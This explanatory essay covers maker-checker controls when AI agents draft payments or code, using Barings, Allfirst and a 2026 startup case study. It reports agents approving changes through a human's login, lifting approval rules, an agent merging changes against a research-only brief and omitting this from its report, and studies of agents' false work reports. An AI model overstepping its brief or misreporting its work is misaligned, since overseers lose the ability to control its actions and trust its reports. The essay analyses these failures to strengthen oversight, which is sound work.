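# Segregation of duties when an AI system drafts transactions and a human approves them

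## How maker-checker controls work and what they assume

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no single actor can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. Banks and finance departments apply it to almost everything that moves money or changes accounting records. Its most common form is maker-checker control, which bankers also call the four-eyes principle. One person, the maker, prepares a payment, an accounting entry or a system change, and a different person, the checker, must review and approve it before it takes effect. Requiring two signatures on a company cheque is an old version of the same idea. Maker-checker control protects against fraud, because a thief needs an accomplice, and against honest mistakes, because the second person may notice what the first got wrong.

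For most of the control's history, people filled both roles. Banks have now begun to give part of the maker's work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take steps in other software, such as reading an invoice and drafting the payment. A human still approves the draft, so the paperwork looks much the same, but the protection has always depended on conditions that the paperwork does not record. An ordinary supplier payment illustrates most of them.

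### One payment from invoice to bank statement

Suppose a manufacturer orders 40 pumps at $250 each. A buyer raises the purchase order, and a manager with a large enough spending limit authorises it. When the pumps arrive, a receiving clerk counts them and records the delivery. The supplier then sends an invoice for $10,000 to accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers. Another clerk there, the maker, enters the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account.

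The checker, a colleague in the same team, compares the entry with the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record. Accountants call this a three-way match. It catches an invoice for 50 pumps when only 40 were delivered, and an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. A careful checker also compares the bank account with the one on file for that supplier, since a forged invoice may differ from a genuine one only there. If everything matches, the checker approves the payment and it joins a batch. A final approver in treasury, the department that manages the company's cash, then releases the batch to the bank. The final approver sees a couple of hundred payments and a grand total on the screen, and so mostly relies on the people who handled the payments earlier.

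The next morning, an employee who had no part in the payment compares the bank statement with the company's ledger. This is called reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same activity after the event to find differences, known as breaks. If the bank paid $100,000 and the ledger has $10,000, there is a break. But if the clerk sent the right amount to the wrong account, the two totals agree and the comparison finds nothing. The company may not discover this mistake until the supplier asks for its money.

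Auditors sort these jobs into four functions: authorising, recording, custody and reconciling. Custody means control of the asset itself, such as holding warehouse stock or having access to the bank account. Ideally nobody holds more than one of the four, because a second function can let a person hide a theft. An employee who opens customers' cheques and can also write off debts can pocket a cheque and cancel the debt, so the customer never gets the reminder that would have exposed the theft. Someone who can both set up a supplier and approve its invoices can pay a company that does not exist. A bookkeeper who reconciles their own ledger can explain away every discrepancy. Small firms often cannot staff four roles, so they use other checks, such as having the owner read the bank statements.

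Approval is a preventive control because it comes before the payment takes effect. Reconciliation is a detective control because it finds errors afterwards, when the money may not be recoverable. Prevention is usually better for a wire transfer to a stranger. But the person who reconciles has an outside record of what happened, while the checker sees only what the maker proposes. Reconciliation against the bank's records can also find a payment that was never submitted for approval, which a checker cannot stop. A firm therefore needs both controls, even when one of them works well.

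### The formal rule

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. They credited Roger Needham with the observation that requiring two keys makes a lock more robust, because no single accident or breach of trust can then open it.

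Most later work starts from *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that military systems exist mainly to keep secrets, whereas businesses care more that their records are right. They proposed two mechanisms. The first is the well-formed transaction, which lets users change important data only through vetted programs, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires every entry to have a matching one. This keeps the records consistent with each other, but it cannot ensure that they match reality, because the computer cannot check what is physically in the warehouse. The second mechanism, separation of duty, addresses that problem. Their example was a purchase much like the one above, in four steps: authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival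 of the invoice, and authorise the payment. If a different person performs each step, the records should match reality unless some of those people conspire.

In their formal model, the system keeps a list of permissions. Each entry names a user, a program, and the data that user may change with the program, and the system blocks everything not on the list. Somebody must then certify that the list keeps duties separate. The most basic rule is that a person who may create or certify a transaction program may not run it on live data.

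Practitioners soon found the model inadequate. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland described a widely used security product for financial transactions that separated duties in a sensible, well-defined way but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also gave a commercial example of dynamic separation. Under a dynamic rule, the same clerk may make some payments and check others, but may not do both for the same payment. A fixed list of job titles isn't enough to enforce this, so the system has to record who handled each payment.

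All of these rules are limited because software can establish that two user accounts took part in a payment, but not that the second user looked at anything.

### Five assumptions

At least five conditions must hold for the second approval to be worth having. In the best-known failures of the control, one or more of them did not hold.

A maker-checker control needs two people, but the system checks only that two accounts were used. One employee may know a colleague's password, or one manager may run both the trading desk and the office that records its trades. The audit log will then show two names even though one person controlled both steps.

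An independent check requires the checker to use knowledge and evidence that the maker did not supply. If the clerk attaches a scan of the invoice and the checker compares the entry with the scan, the check will catch a typing error but miss a forged invoice. The same principle applies to checking valves in nuclear plants. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) includes a checklist for plant procedures under which a second person must verify a valve's position by going to the valve, not by reading the log entry or the tag. Up to three-quarters of undetected valve misalignments arose while staff were restoring equipment to service, when such physical checks were least likely.

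The maker and checker must have no shared interest in concealment. Collusion, whether between the two or between one of them and an outsider, defeats the control completely. Clark and Wilson acknowledged this and proposed choosing the people for each operation at random, so that a conspirator could not count on being paired with an accomplice. Even without bribery, two honest colleagues whose bonuses both depend on a clean quarter share a reason to let an awkward entry pass.

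The checker must be able and willing to refuse a transaction. This requires time, training, access to the records and enough standing to resist pressure. For example, a junior employee who holds up a senior trader's payment late on a Friday needs to know that someone will back the decision. Even without pressure, checkers can become complacent and approve drafts with too little scrutiny because past drafts were right or most alarms were false, so a reliable maker encourages complacency.

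Finally, the control works only if no one can circumvent it by arranging transactions so that the checker never examines them or finds nothing wrong. An employee might split a $30,000 payment into three when approval starts at $25,000, or use an emergency procedure that skips the queue. A subtler method is to change the bank account in the supplier file, so that every later payment to that supplier passes a genuine check but goes to the thief.

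Clark and Wilson's permission list mainly addresses the first and last of these conditions. The software does not control the checker's evidence, loyalty or courage to object. These vary in degree, so it is useful to ask how much protection remains when the checker is only partly independent.

### What a dependent check is worth

The most widely used method for calculating the chance that both maker and checker err comes from nuclear safety, where one operator may have to catch another's slip. Swain and Guttmann developed it at Sandia Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their central concept is dependence, which here means how much the maker's error raises the likelihood of the checker's error.

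Let N be the share of the maker's errors that a checker would miss when working wholly independently, and let *a* be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The share the checker actually misses is

a + (1 − a)N.

One way to read the formula is that in a fraction *a* of cases the checker simply follows the maker into the error, and in the remaining cases works alone and misses the usual share. Swain and Guttmann set five levels, with *a* at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate the five resulting equations from the handbook's final edition of 1983 and combine them into the single expression above. (THERP is the name of the handbook's method.)

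In this example, makers commit 50 errors in 10,000 payments. The values of N below are illustrative, not measured rates for any payments team.

| Dependence | Share of errors missed | Errors left if N = 0.1 | Errors left if N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5 | 0.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| Complete | 1 | 50 | 50 |

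In the column for N = 0.1, the same checker lets through 5 errors when the check is independent of the maker's work and 27 or 28 when it is highly dependent on it. Between the two columns, the checker becomes ten times as accurate, which removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors under independence but less than a tenth under high dependence. A bank with high dependence could therefore spend heavily on training its reviewers and see very little improvement. Giving them a different source of information would reduce errors far more.

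Extra approvers help less than expected for the same reason. Suppose the final approver rechecks whatever the checker passed, and depends on the checker as much as the checker depends on the maker. The method considers only the immediately preceding task, so the same factor applies again. Under high dependence with N = 0.1, the 27.5 errors fall to about 15, whereas a single independent checker leaves 5. Three people approved the payment that Citibank sent by mistake to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020, but we can't judge how much protection that gave without knowing what each of them looked at.

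Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines for choosing the level of dependence between two tasks, and advise taking the higher of two levels when in doubt. Dependence rises as the tasks come closer together in time and space, and as the people doing them become more similar in status, training and responsibility. Swain and Guttmann use a tax return as an example. A firm that prepares the return from a customer's own list of expenses depends completely on that list, so it won't catch a false but believable figure. If the customer also works out the return separately, the two sets of arithmetic are independent. When a taxpayer working alone rechecks a column of figures by adding it from the top again, the recheck is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time may look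 like an 8 again. A taxpayer who misreads an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misread it the same way the next day.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, describe a case in which, after a small leak of reactor coolant, one operator handles the control panels while a second is on the telephone directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant. The second operator is competent and in the same room, but is busy and mostly trusts the first to operate the panels correctly. Bell and Swain assign high dependence between the two and judge that the second operator will catch about half of the first one's errors. Many managers who approve payments between meetings are in a similar position to the second operator.

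Swain and Guttmann's whole scheme rests on judgment. They chose their weights because the results looked believable. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made double failures look implausibly rare, and an even division into quarters because the step from zero to low dependence came out too large. They called the values interim and doubted that anyone would fully resolve the problem. Yang and Park write that analysts still use the equations unchanged more than forty years later, although the weights never had a documented technical basis.

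They tried to measure dependence themselves, using student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates of *a* ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions in a pair, so the figures are weak evidence about one person checking another. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different windows of the control display, which fits the idea that a checker should not work from the maker's screen. But the regression behind that figure explained only about a third of the variation, and I would not build a control on it. The formulas are useful for reasoning about which changes to a check matter a lot and which hardly matter, but they cannot predict how many bad payments a given bank will send.

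### What AI agents draft in late 2026

The clearest public example of an AI maker in banking is at BNY, the American custody bank. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the bank about an unsettled transfer when it is the middle of the night in New York. An agent can read the email, find the records and draft an answer, which a human manager reviews before it goes to the client. BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%.

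The agent is the maker and the manager is the checker, though the draft is a message about a payment, not the payment itself. The account of the review step comes from a case study by Microsoft, which sells such software. The 80% figure measures backlog, not how often the manager corrected a draft or how often a wrong one went out. The agent gathers the records as well as writing the reply, so the manager has no independent evidence without looking beyond those records, for example by looking up the transfer in the payment system.

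PYMNTS reports that DBS, the Singapore bank, has turned the know-how of its best bankers into software. This may well produce better drafts, but if the reviewers learned the job from the same bankers, the agent and reviewers will tend to have the same blind spots. Under Swain and Guttmann's guideline on similar training, this increases the dependence between them.

Volume has also changed. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), and Anthropic counts the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 among its users. Processing an email may not involve drafting a reply, but if every email led to a draft and a person spent one minute reading each, the reading would take 2,000 hours a day, or the full working time of 250 people. A bank that wants the savings will be tempted to spend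 less than a minute on each draft or to review only a sample.

A similar arrangement exists in benefits administration, a field close to finance. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026) reports that WTW, a benefits and insurance adviser, uses AI agents to send employees' benefits choices to 160 outside vendors, which then set up the coverage, and that people still sign off.

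Makers also produce system changes, and banks disagree about who should be allowed to make them with AI help. Goldman Sachs has restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, while BNY opens them to staff in general, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). Goldman's policy limits makers to a smaller, more skilled group. BNY's policy relies more on code reviewers, because employees who don't know how to program can't catch the tool's mistakes.

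Bank customers are also starting to use AI agents. In June 2026, two industry leaders told a banking conference that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A bank's checker has traditionally been able to call the customer and ask whether a payment is genuine. If an agent drafted the instruction, the person who answers may know no more about it than the bank does.

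## One actor in both roles: Barings in 1995 and a London startup in 2026

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million on unauthorised bets. Leeson was general manager and head trader of the bank's Singapore futures subsidiary. He also ran its back office, which records, confirms and settles trades, so he supervised the people who should have been checking his trades. The official account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised for Parliament on the day it came out (Hansard, 1995).

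### How Leeson used the back office

London had authorised Leeson to do a low-risk trade called switching. Osaka and Singapore both listed futures on the Nikkei, a Japanese share index. When the two prices differed, he was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one, so that gains and losses from a move in the index would cancel out. In fact he was betting on the direction of the market and hiding the bets in account 88888. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the Board's report, explains how the account stayed hidden. The subsidiary's own system listed it as an error account, where brokers hold trades that they can't reconcile immediately. In July 1992 Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports to London, and it stayed out until the collapse.

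Leeson also used account 88888 to produce the profits that made his reputation. On the exchange floor, he traded between 88888 and a switching account at the market price, then told the settlement staff to enter different prices in the books. On 23 January 1995, for example, he bought 3,000 contracts for 88888 at 17,810, but the books showed an average price of 18,815. On paper, this moved about 1.5 billion yen of profit into the switching account and left 88888 with a matching loss. A trader with no authority over the settlement staff would have needed an accomplice among them.

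Leeson could also get around reconciliation. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* summarises a High Court judgment on a claim against the subsidiary's auditors. In most months from February 1993, Leeson arranged false entries that brought the balance on account 88888 to zero at month end, and his office reversed them the next day. The court held that the auditors could reasonably assume an account with a zero balance had no open positions.

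London had some evidence that didn't depend on Leeson's books, because it was sending Singapore the money to cover the losses. According to Hansard, nobody there tried to reconcile the requests for funds with any known trading position. Management believed it was lending clients more than £300 million, although those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Managers found account 88888 within hours of Leeson's disappearance, according to an official Singapore report covered by The Independent.

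Barings' internal auditors had described the problem in August 1994. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995), they called Leeson's position "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned of a significant risk that "controls could be overridden by the general manager". They wanted him to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the bank and exchange reconciliations. A regional manager told them that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept all of them. At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was just over £200 million and the group had about £350 million of capital. Barings might have survived if it had found the loss then, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

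The Board concluded that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any control system. The High Court was less critical of combining trading and settlement. It found that small brokers in Singapore usually put one person in charge of both, and that this had increased the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. But the court was deciding what an auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, and it also blamed the subsidiary for failing to supervise how Leeson ran settlements. Small firms still combine roles, and AI agents seem to let them separate those roles, since an agent can take the second one.

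### Agents behind people's accounts

A three-person engineering team in London tried something similar in 2026. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Adam Manji, the team's technical lead, describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a startup building software that analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a service provider protects its clients' data, and planned to show the auditor that a second person had approved every change to its product.

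The team keeps its code on GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing software. A developer or an agent proposes a change, someone other than its author approves it, and required tests run. The change then merges into the main branch, the shared version of the code. This is a maker-checker control, and the change takes effect when it merges.

Manji directed many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some sessions wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. The sessions had no accounts of their own and used Manji's, which could propose a change, approve a colleague's change, merge it, and alter the settings that required approval. The two engineers also wrote code with agents, which used the engineers' accounts.

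The study covers all 786 changes the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji classes 657 of them as agent work. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker. Manji inferred that the other 428 were agent work because they came from the lead's account, where agents did nearly all the work. To find out who had acted, Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions and paired each approval or merge with the agent command that preceded it. A hand check of 30 pairs found one error. The transcripts go back only to 14 September, but they cover the whole period when the team worked under the approval rule. Manji also asked the two engineers five questions.

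Manji then recalculated whether the control had worked for each merge. A merge passed if, before it happened, someone other than its author had approved the exact version that merged and the required tests had succeeded on that version. Until 27 September, administrators could merge without approval, and 103 of 391 merges passed. During a transition that lasted until 2 October, 41 of 59 passed. From 3 October enforcement stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch passed. These figures exclude routine updates that a bot proposed.

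An auditor would be pleased with that last figure. The transcripts show what was behind it:

| Source of the only valid approval | Who opened the change | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead's account, through an agent | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| The lead's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, with agent markers | 57 |
| The lead's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, no markers | 14 |

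The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27% of the total. In 57 of these, an agent helped build the change and another submitted the only approval, but GitHub showed one employee checking another's work.

### Why nobody can tell who decided

GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved, and when. It cannot record whether the account's owner read the change or knew about it. While the rule was in force, the lead's account approved 86 changes other than the bot's, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted every one of those approvals.

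Manji sometimes made the decision and had an agent pass it on, and at other times left the decision to an agent instructed to review the change critically. Both produced the same entry on GitHub, and Manji kept no separate record of which was which, so nobody can now determine how many of the 71 were human decisions.

The auditors at Barings could see from Leeson's duties that powers were concentrated in him, but an auditor at Bashi AI would see two accounts belonging to two real employees. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, and Manji expects that an auditor would take the approvals of those 43 to be the technical lead's own.

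If an agent did decide in most of these cases, the review could still have some value, since a separate session examined the change before approving it. But every agent at the company ran on Claude Code, and Swain and Guttmann's guideline on similar training suggests substantial dependence between two sessions of the same product. Most of the approvals also went through a script that first confirmed that every test had passed, which is a sensible precaution but repeats information the platform already had. The study did not measure how many faults these reviews caught, so any estimate of the dependence is a guess.

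It is also uncertain whether a person reviewed all of the 192 changes that an engineer's account approved. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using review agents as well.

### What else the account could do

On 19 August, Manji's team gave an agent a research task and told it to report back and take no action. The agent merged two changes and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, and the team found out from a routine query. The only evidence is a note from the same day, since no transcript that old survives. Separate working folders now stop the agents from interfering with each other's files, but an agent with a research brief could still merge an approved change through the lead's account.

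The team usually responded to such incidents by writing another instruction. Between 21 September and 8 October it recorded 45 standing corrections for agents to read. Manji, with a model's help, classified three of them as fully enforced by technical mechanisms, seven as partly enforced, and the other 35 as only text.

The lead's account could also switch off the approval rule. On 25 September one agent session extended the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another lifted it. That session and its helpers merged nine changes before restoring the rule. Four days later a script reduced the required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. More suspensions followed during urgent security work. Most of these merges followed an emergency procedure the team had recorded, so the agents were not necessarily defying anyone. But the rule does not really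 constrain an agent that can suspend it whenever it has a reason to. Every settings change in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts would not show changes a person made on GitHub's website.

With the rule suspended, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard, and on 1 October it failed. It read a general summary of test results instead of the result of the required test, and it merged four changes that the team's log then listed as having passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the mistake may have done little harm. This was a programming error, whereas Leeson falsified his books on purpose, but the evidence has a similar weakness because agents helped write the log meant to show whether agents had followed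 the procedure.

Agents can also act faster than any reviewer can follow. On 14 October, one of them merged seven changes in 58 seconds, on working branches that the approval rule didn't cover. Tests for six of the seven didn't start until about 8 to 11 minutes later. This broke no rule, and the combined result went through a fresh approval and a passing test before it entered the main branch. However, GitHub's history lists the technical lead as the person who performed the seven merges.

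A human checker's objection can also have no effect. On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the software would otherwise have accepted as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as full approvals, and both changes merged through the lead's account before anyone had made the fix. The team tracked the fix in a separate issue, but the merge rule did not check that issue. A payments checker who types "fine once the supplier confirms the account" and then clicks approve would have the same problem.

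### When a second look helped

The two engineers gave Manji similar accounts of which reviews were worth doing. The first said that useful reviews "tested the claim against real domain data", while poor ones only confirmed what the automated tests had already shown. This engineer once ran an agent's test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed on the platform, "green by luck". The second engineer found that review mattered when it compared the change with "something outside the diff, like boundary values" (a diff is the list of changed lines, and boundary values are inputs at the edge of what the program should accept). Review added little when the engineer read only the diff, "like a model would".

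In both accounts, the useful reviews were independent checks, much like going to the valve in Swain and Guttmann's plant procedures.

The engineers' other answers show how much of the reading they had handed to agents. Asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, the first answered 3 out of 5 and the second 4. The first engineer has agents read the change, run the tests and draft a review, then tests their findings and decides what to post. The approval therefore still rests on a person's judgment, but a reviewer who starts from an agent's list of problems will tend to miss whatever the agent missed. Neither engineer was confident of knowing when an agent had prepared a change from a colleague's account, scoring this 2 and 3 respectively.

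These answers come from two people commenting on their manager's project, and the rest of the study calls for similar caution. It covers one company and one code repository, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. The 27% figure applies to Bashi AI and is not evidence of how often agents approve anything at a bank.

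Code also differs from payments because a team can usually reverse a bad software change, while a wire transfer may be impossible to recover, and few payments go through a check as thorough as an automated test. But a bank's checkers also approve system changes, including changes to the software that makes the payments. And the identity problem arises wherever an agent works through a person's login, whatever the agent is drafting.

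Manji argues that agents created no new kind of control failure here. People shared passwords and ignored written rules long before 2026. In Manji's view, agents made these old weaknesses much more frequent and attached a person's name to each one. The evidence supports this for Bashi AI. The one apparent exception, the agent that ignored its research brief, resembles an employee who exceeds their authority.

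### The AWS outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the previous December. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the story, which relied on four unnamed people. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and its response was to "delete and recreate the environment", a detail TechTarget attributes to a single anonymous source. According to The Decoder's summary, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents the Financial Times described, the engineers could make the changes without the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

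Amazon rejected most of this. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". It also disclosed that it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live production systems.

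The two sides disagree about who was to blame and the scale of the incident, but less about the control. Amazon says someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions, and that peer review became mandatory only afterwards. It didn't address in its reply whether a second person had approved the December changes. Amazon is right that an engineer could have done the same damage without AI. That is a good reason to attach the approval requirement to the action, so that it applies to any person or system using the role.

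Amazon published a second rebuttal in March, about outages on its shopping site. In one incident, an engineer did follow inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Separate permissions would not have prevented this, because a person took the action. The engineer would have needed another source to check the advice against.

### Separating the agent from the approver

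Manji's first recommendation is to give agents their own identities, so that the record shows whether an agent or a person acted. Separate identities are not enough, because a GitHub account with permission to propose changes can also submit reviews. The approval rule must therefore exclude agents. A team can do this by keeping a list of people and setting the platform to require approval from one of them. Agents can then propose, comment on and even merge changes, but their approvals don't count towards the requirement.

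Separate identities could also open a new gap. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and the agent submits it under its own name, the engineer can approve it as if it were a colleague's work. The record will show two identities, although one person requested and approved the change. GitHub guards against this with its own coding agent by not counting the approval of whoever requested the change. A finance department would need the same rule for a clerk who tells an agent to draft a payment and then tries to approve it.

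Companies differ on whether an agent should ever count as a checker. Manji notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal change but don't approve any, while GitHub has allowed its reviewing agent's approvals to count towards the required number since September 2026. GitHub's policy may be reasonable for low-risk changes, but it is no longer a two-person control, and a company that adopts it should tell its auditor.

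Approval rights give no protection if the agent can use the approver's login. Manji proposes that a person's decision should arrive through a channel no agent can use, such as an account that agents never have access to. An agent's note saying the lead approved would not be independent evidence, because the agent could write it without asking the lead.

Only people should be able to change the approval rule, and the company should log every change and the reason for it. In a payments system, the same controls would cover approval limits, the list of approvers, and the supplier file with its bank account numbers. Manji also suggests running the recalculation of past merges on a schedule, as a kind of reconciliation that can find merges that bypassed the rule. It needed only about a thousand read-only queries for all 786 changes. It should run from an account that the agents can't use. It would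 still have passed the 71, because it can only check for a second account, not a second person.

Even with all of this in place, an approval would show only that a person had given it, so Manji advises teams to write down what their approvals mean. When the first engineer approves a change, it means they have tested the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not necessarily that they have read every line.

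Most of these remedies are untested. Bashi AI had only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist in place during the study, a merge script that reads the required test directly. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account, though Manji planned to give them their own identity before the auditor tested the controls.

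## Checking with data the maker supplied: Allfirst, 2002

Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB), lost $691.2 million on currency trades that one of its traders, John Rusnak, had been hiding for years. AIB's *Form 20-F* dates the losses from 1997 to 2002. Unlike Leeson at Barings, Rusnak did not run the back office, and a separate risk-control group measured how much he stood to lose. But Rusnak himself supplied much of the information that both groups used to check him.

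The fullest account is Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), known as the Ludwig report after the firm's head, Eugene Ludwig. The investigators had about 30 days and could not compel testimony, and Rusnak refused to speak to them, so they called their findings preliminary.

### How two fictitious options hid a loss

Rusnak was mostly betting on which way currencies would move, but he told his managers that he profited from small price differences between currency options and the currencies themselves. Around 1997, he lost heavily when the yen fell. To hide the loss, he put an invented asset of similar size on the bank's books.

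Rusnak did this with put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell a currency at a fixed price. If that price is far above the market price, the option is already valuable, so the buyer pays a large sum for it, called the premium. Rusnak typically entered two fake trades at once with the same bank in Tokyo or Singapore. One showed Allfirst selling a put for, say, $10 million, and the other showed it buying a put on the same currency, at the same fixed price, for the same premium. Because the two premiums cancelled out, nobody expected any cash to move.

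The two options differed only in their expiry dates. The one Allfirst had supposedly sold expired that same day, while the one it had supposedly bought lasted about a month. By evening the liability had disappeared, leaving an apparent asset of $10 million to cover $10 million of real losses. When the remaining option was about to expire, Rusnak replaced it with a new pair.

Someone who understood options could have spotted the problem from the two tickets alone. A one-day option and a one-month option should not cost the same, and no real bank would let a valuable option expire unused. But Allfirst had no report listing options that expired on the day they were written, and its software raised no alert when a valuable one expired unused.

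The back office should have caught the fraud anyway, because bank policy required it to confirm with the other party that each trade existed. At first Rusnak forged the confirmations. From September 1998 he mostly didn't need to, because he had apparently persuaded a back-office employee that offsetting pairs needed no confirmation when no net cash changed hands. Skipping these confirmations also spared staff from calling Tokyo or Singapore in the middle of the night. The employee said more senior staff had agreed to the exemption at a meeting in early 2000, but the investigators found nobody to corroborate this, and the practice had started well before then.

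Even when the back office queried a trade, it sometimes accepted evidence that Rusnak himself supplied. In about June 2000 it asked about a missing confirmation, and managers accepted one Rusnak produced, which dated the trade to the day of the query rather than the earlier date in the books.

### Exchange rates from the trader's computer

The risk-control group needed current exchange rates to value Rusnak's positions. It had once printed them from Reuters, the market data service, and checked them by hand. In 2000 an analyst in the group proposed a spreadsheet that would collect them automatically. Rusnak said he needed the rates to monitor his own risk limit and suggested feeding them in from one of his files. The analyst then built a system that downloaded the rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and from there to a database that the whole department used.

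In July 2000 an analyst from a separate risk-assessment team noticed this and wrote, "This is a failed procedure." She asked why the back office couldn't get the rates itself, and learned that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a data feed. The following spring her team obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, Rusnak's two main currencies, drew on links to his computer that bypassed Reuters. The back office didn't start using a download that only it could open until October 2001.

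Nobody then went back to check whether Rusnak had changed any rates. His prices matched an independent source at the time of the repair, which reassured internal auditors. AIB's trading experts later established that he had manipulated prices until about April 2001, when the risk-assessment team obtained the spreadsheet.

Rusnak also gave the risk-control group a list of trades supposedly made late in the day, which reduced his apparent risk. These trades were false, and comparing them with the next day's records would have exposed them. Such trades appeared on 52 of the 58 days AIB sampled.

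In Swain and Guttmann's terms, dependence between the trader and the staff who valued his positions was close to complete. A false rate on his computer became a false rate in their database, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped them. Better training would have helped with the options, because the tickets obviously made no sense.

### A night of telephone calls

In December 2001 a back-office supervisor saw two option tickets without confirmations on the employee's desk. He pointed out that every trade needed one, and that these two did not really offset each other because their expiry dates differed. He says he told the employee to confirm them and all similar trades. On 30 January 2002 the supervisor found two more unconfirmed tickets, and a search found 12 unconfirmed trades in all. The employee telephoned the Asian banks that night. They either had no record of the options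 or did not trade such options.

Rusnak left 12 written confirmations on the employee's desk on 1 February. He had made them on his computer, with counterfeit logos, and kept them in a file called "fake docs". The back office thought they looked false and insisted on confirming by telephone. Rusnak did not come to work on Monday 4 February.

The treasurer had separately become worried about the volume of Rusnak's trading and was closing his positions, so the fraud might have come out soon anyway. But the calls exposed it in one night, and the bank could have made them years earlier. The hidden loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999, $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001.

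An audit in August 2000 came close to finding the false currency options. The auditors checked whether the back office had properly confirmed 25 transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. Promontory Financial Group calculated that checking four more options would have raised the chance of finding a false one to over 95%.

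### When an agent writes the supporting note

An AI agent that drafts a payment can also write the case for approving it. For the 40 pumps in the earlier example, it might write, "Invoice matches purchase order and delivery record. Bank account matches supplier file." A checker who relies on that note is in much the same position as Allfirst's risk-control group. The note can mislead the checker even if the agent has no motive to deceive, because the agent can write it without making the comparisons.

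Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from programming, where researchers can compare an agent's report with a log of its actions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. In a separate set of cases where the agent admitted a mistake after a user objected, the most common fault was overstating success. One agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code was discarding every instruction to create a table.

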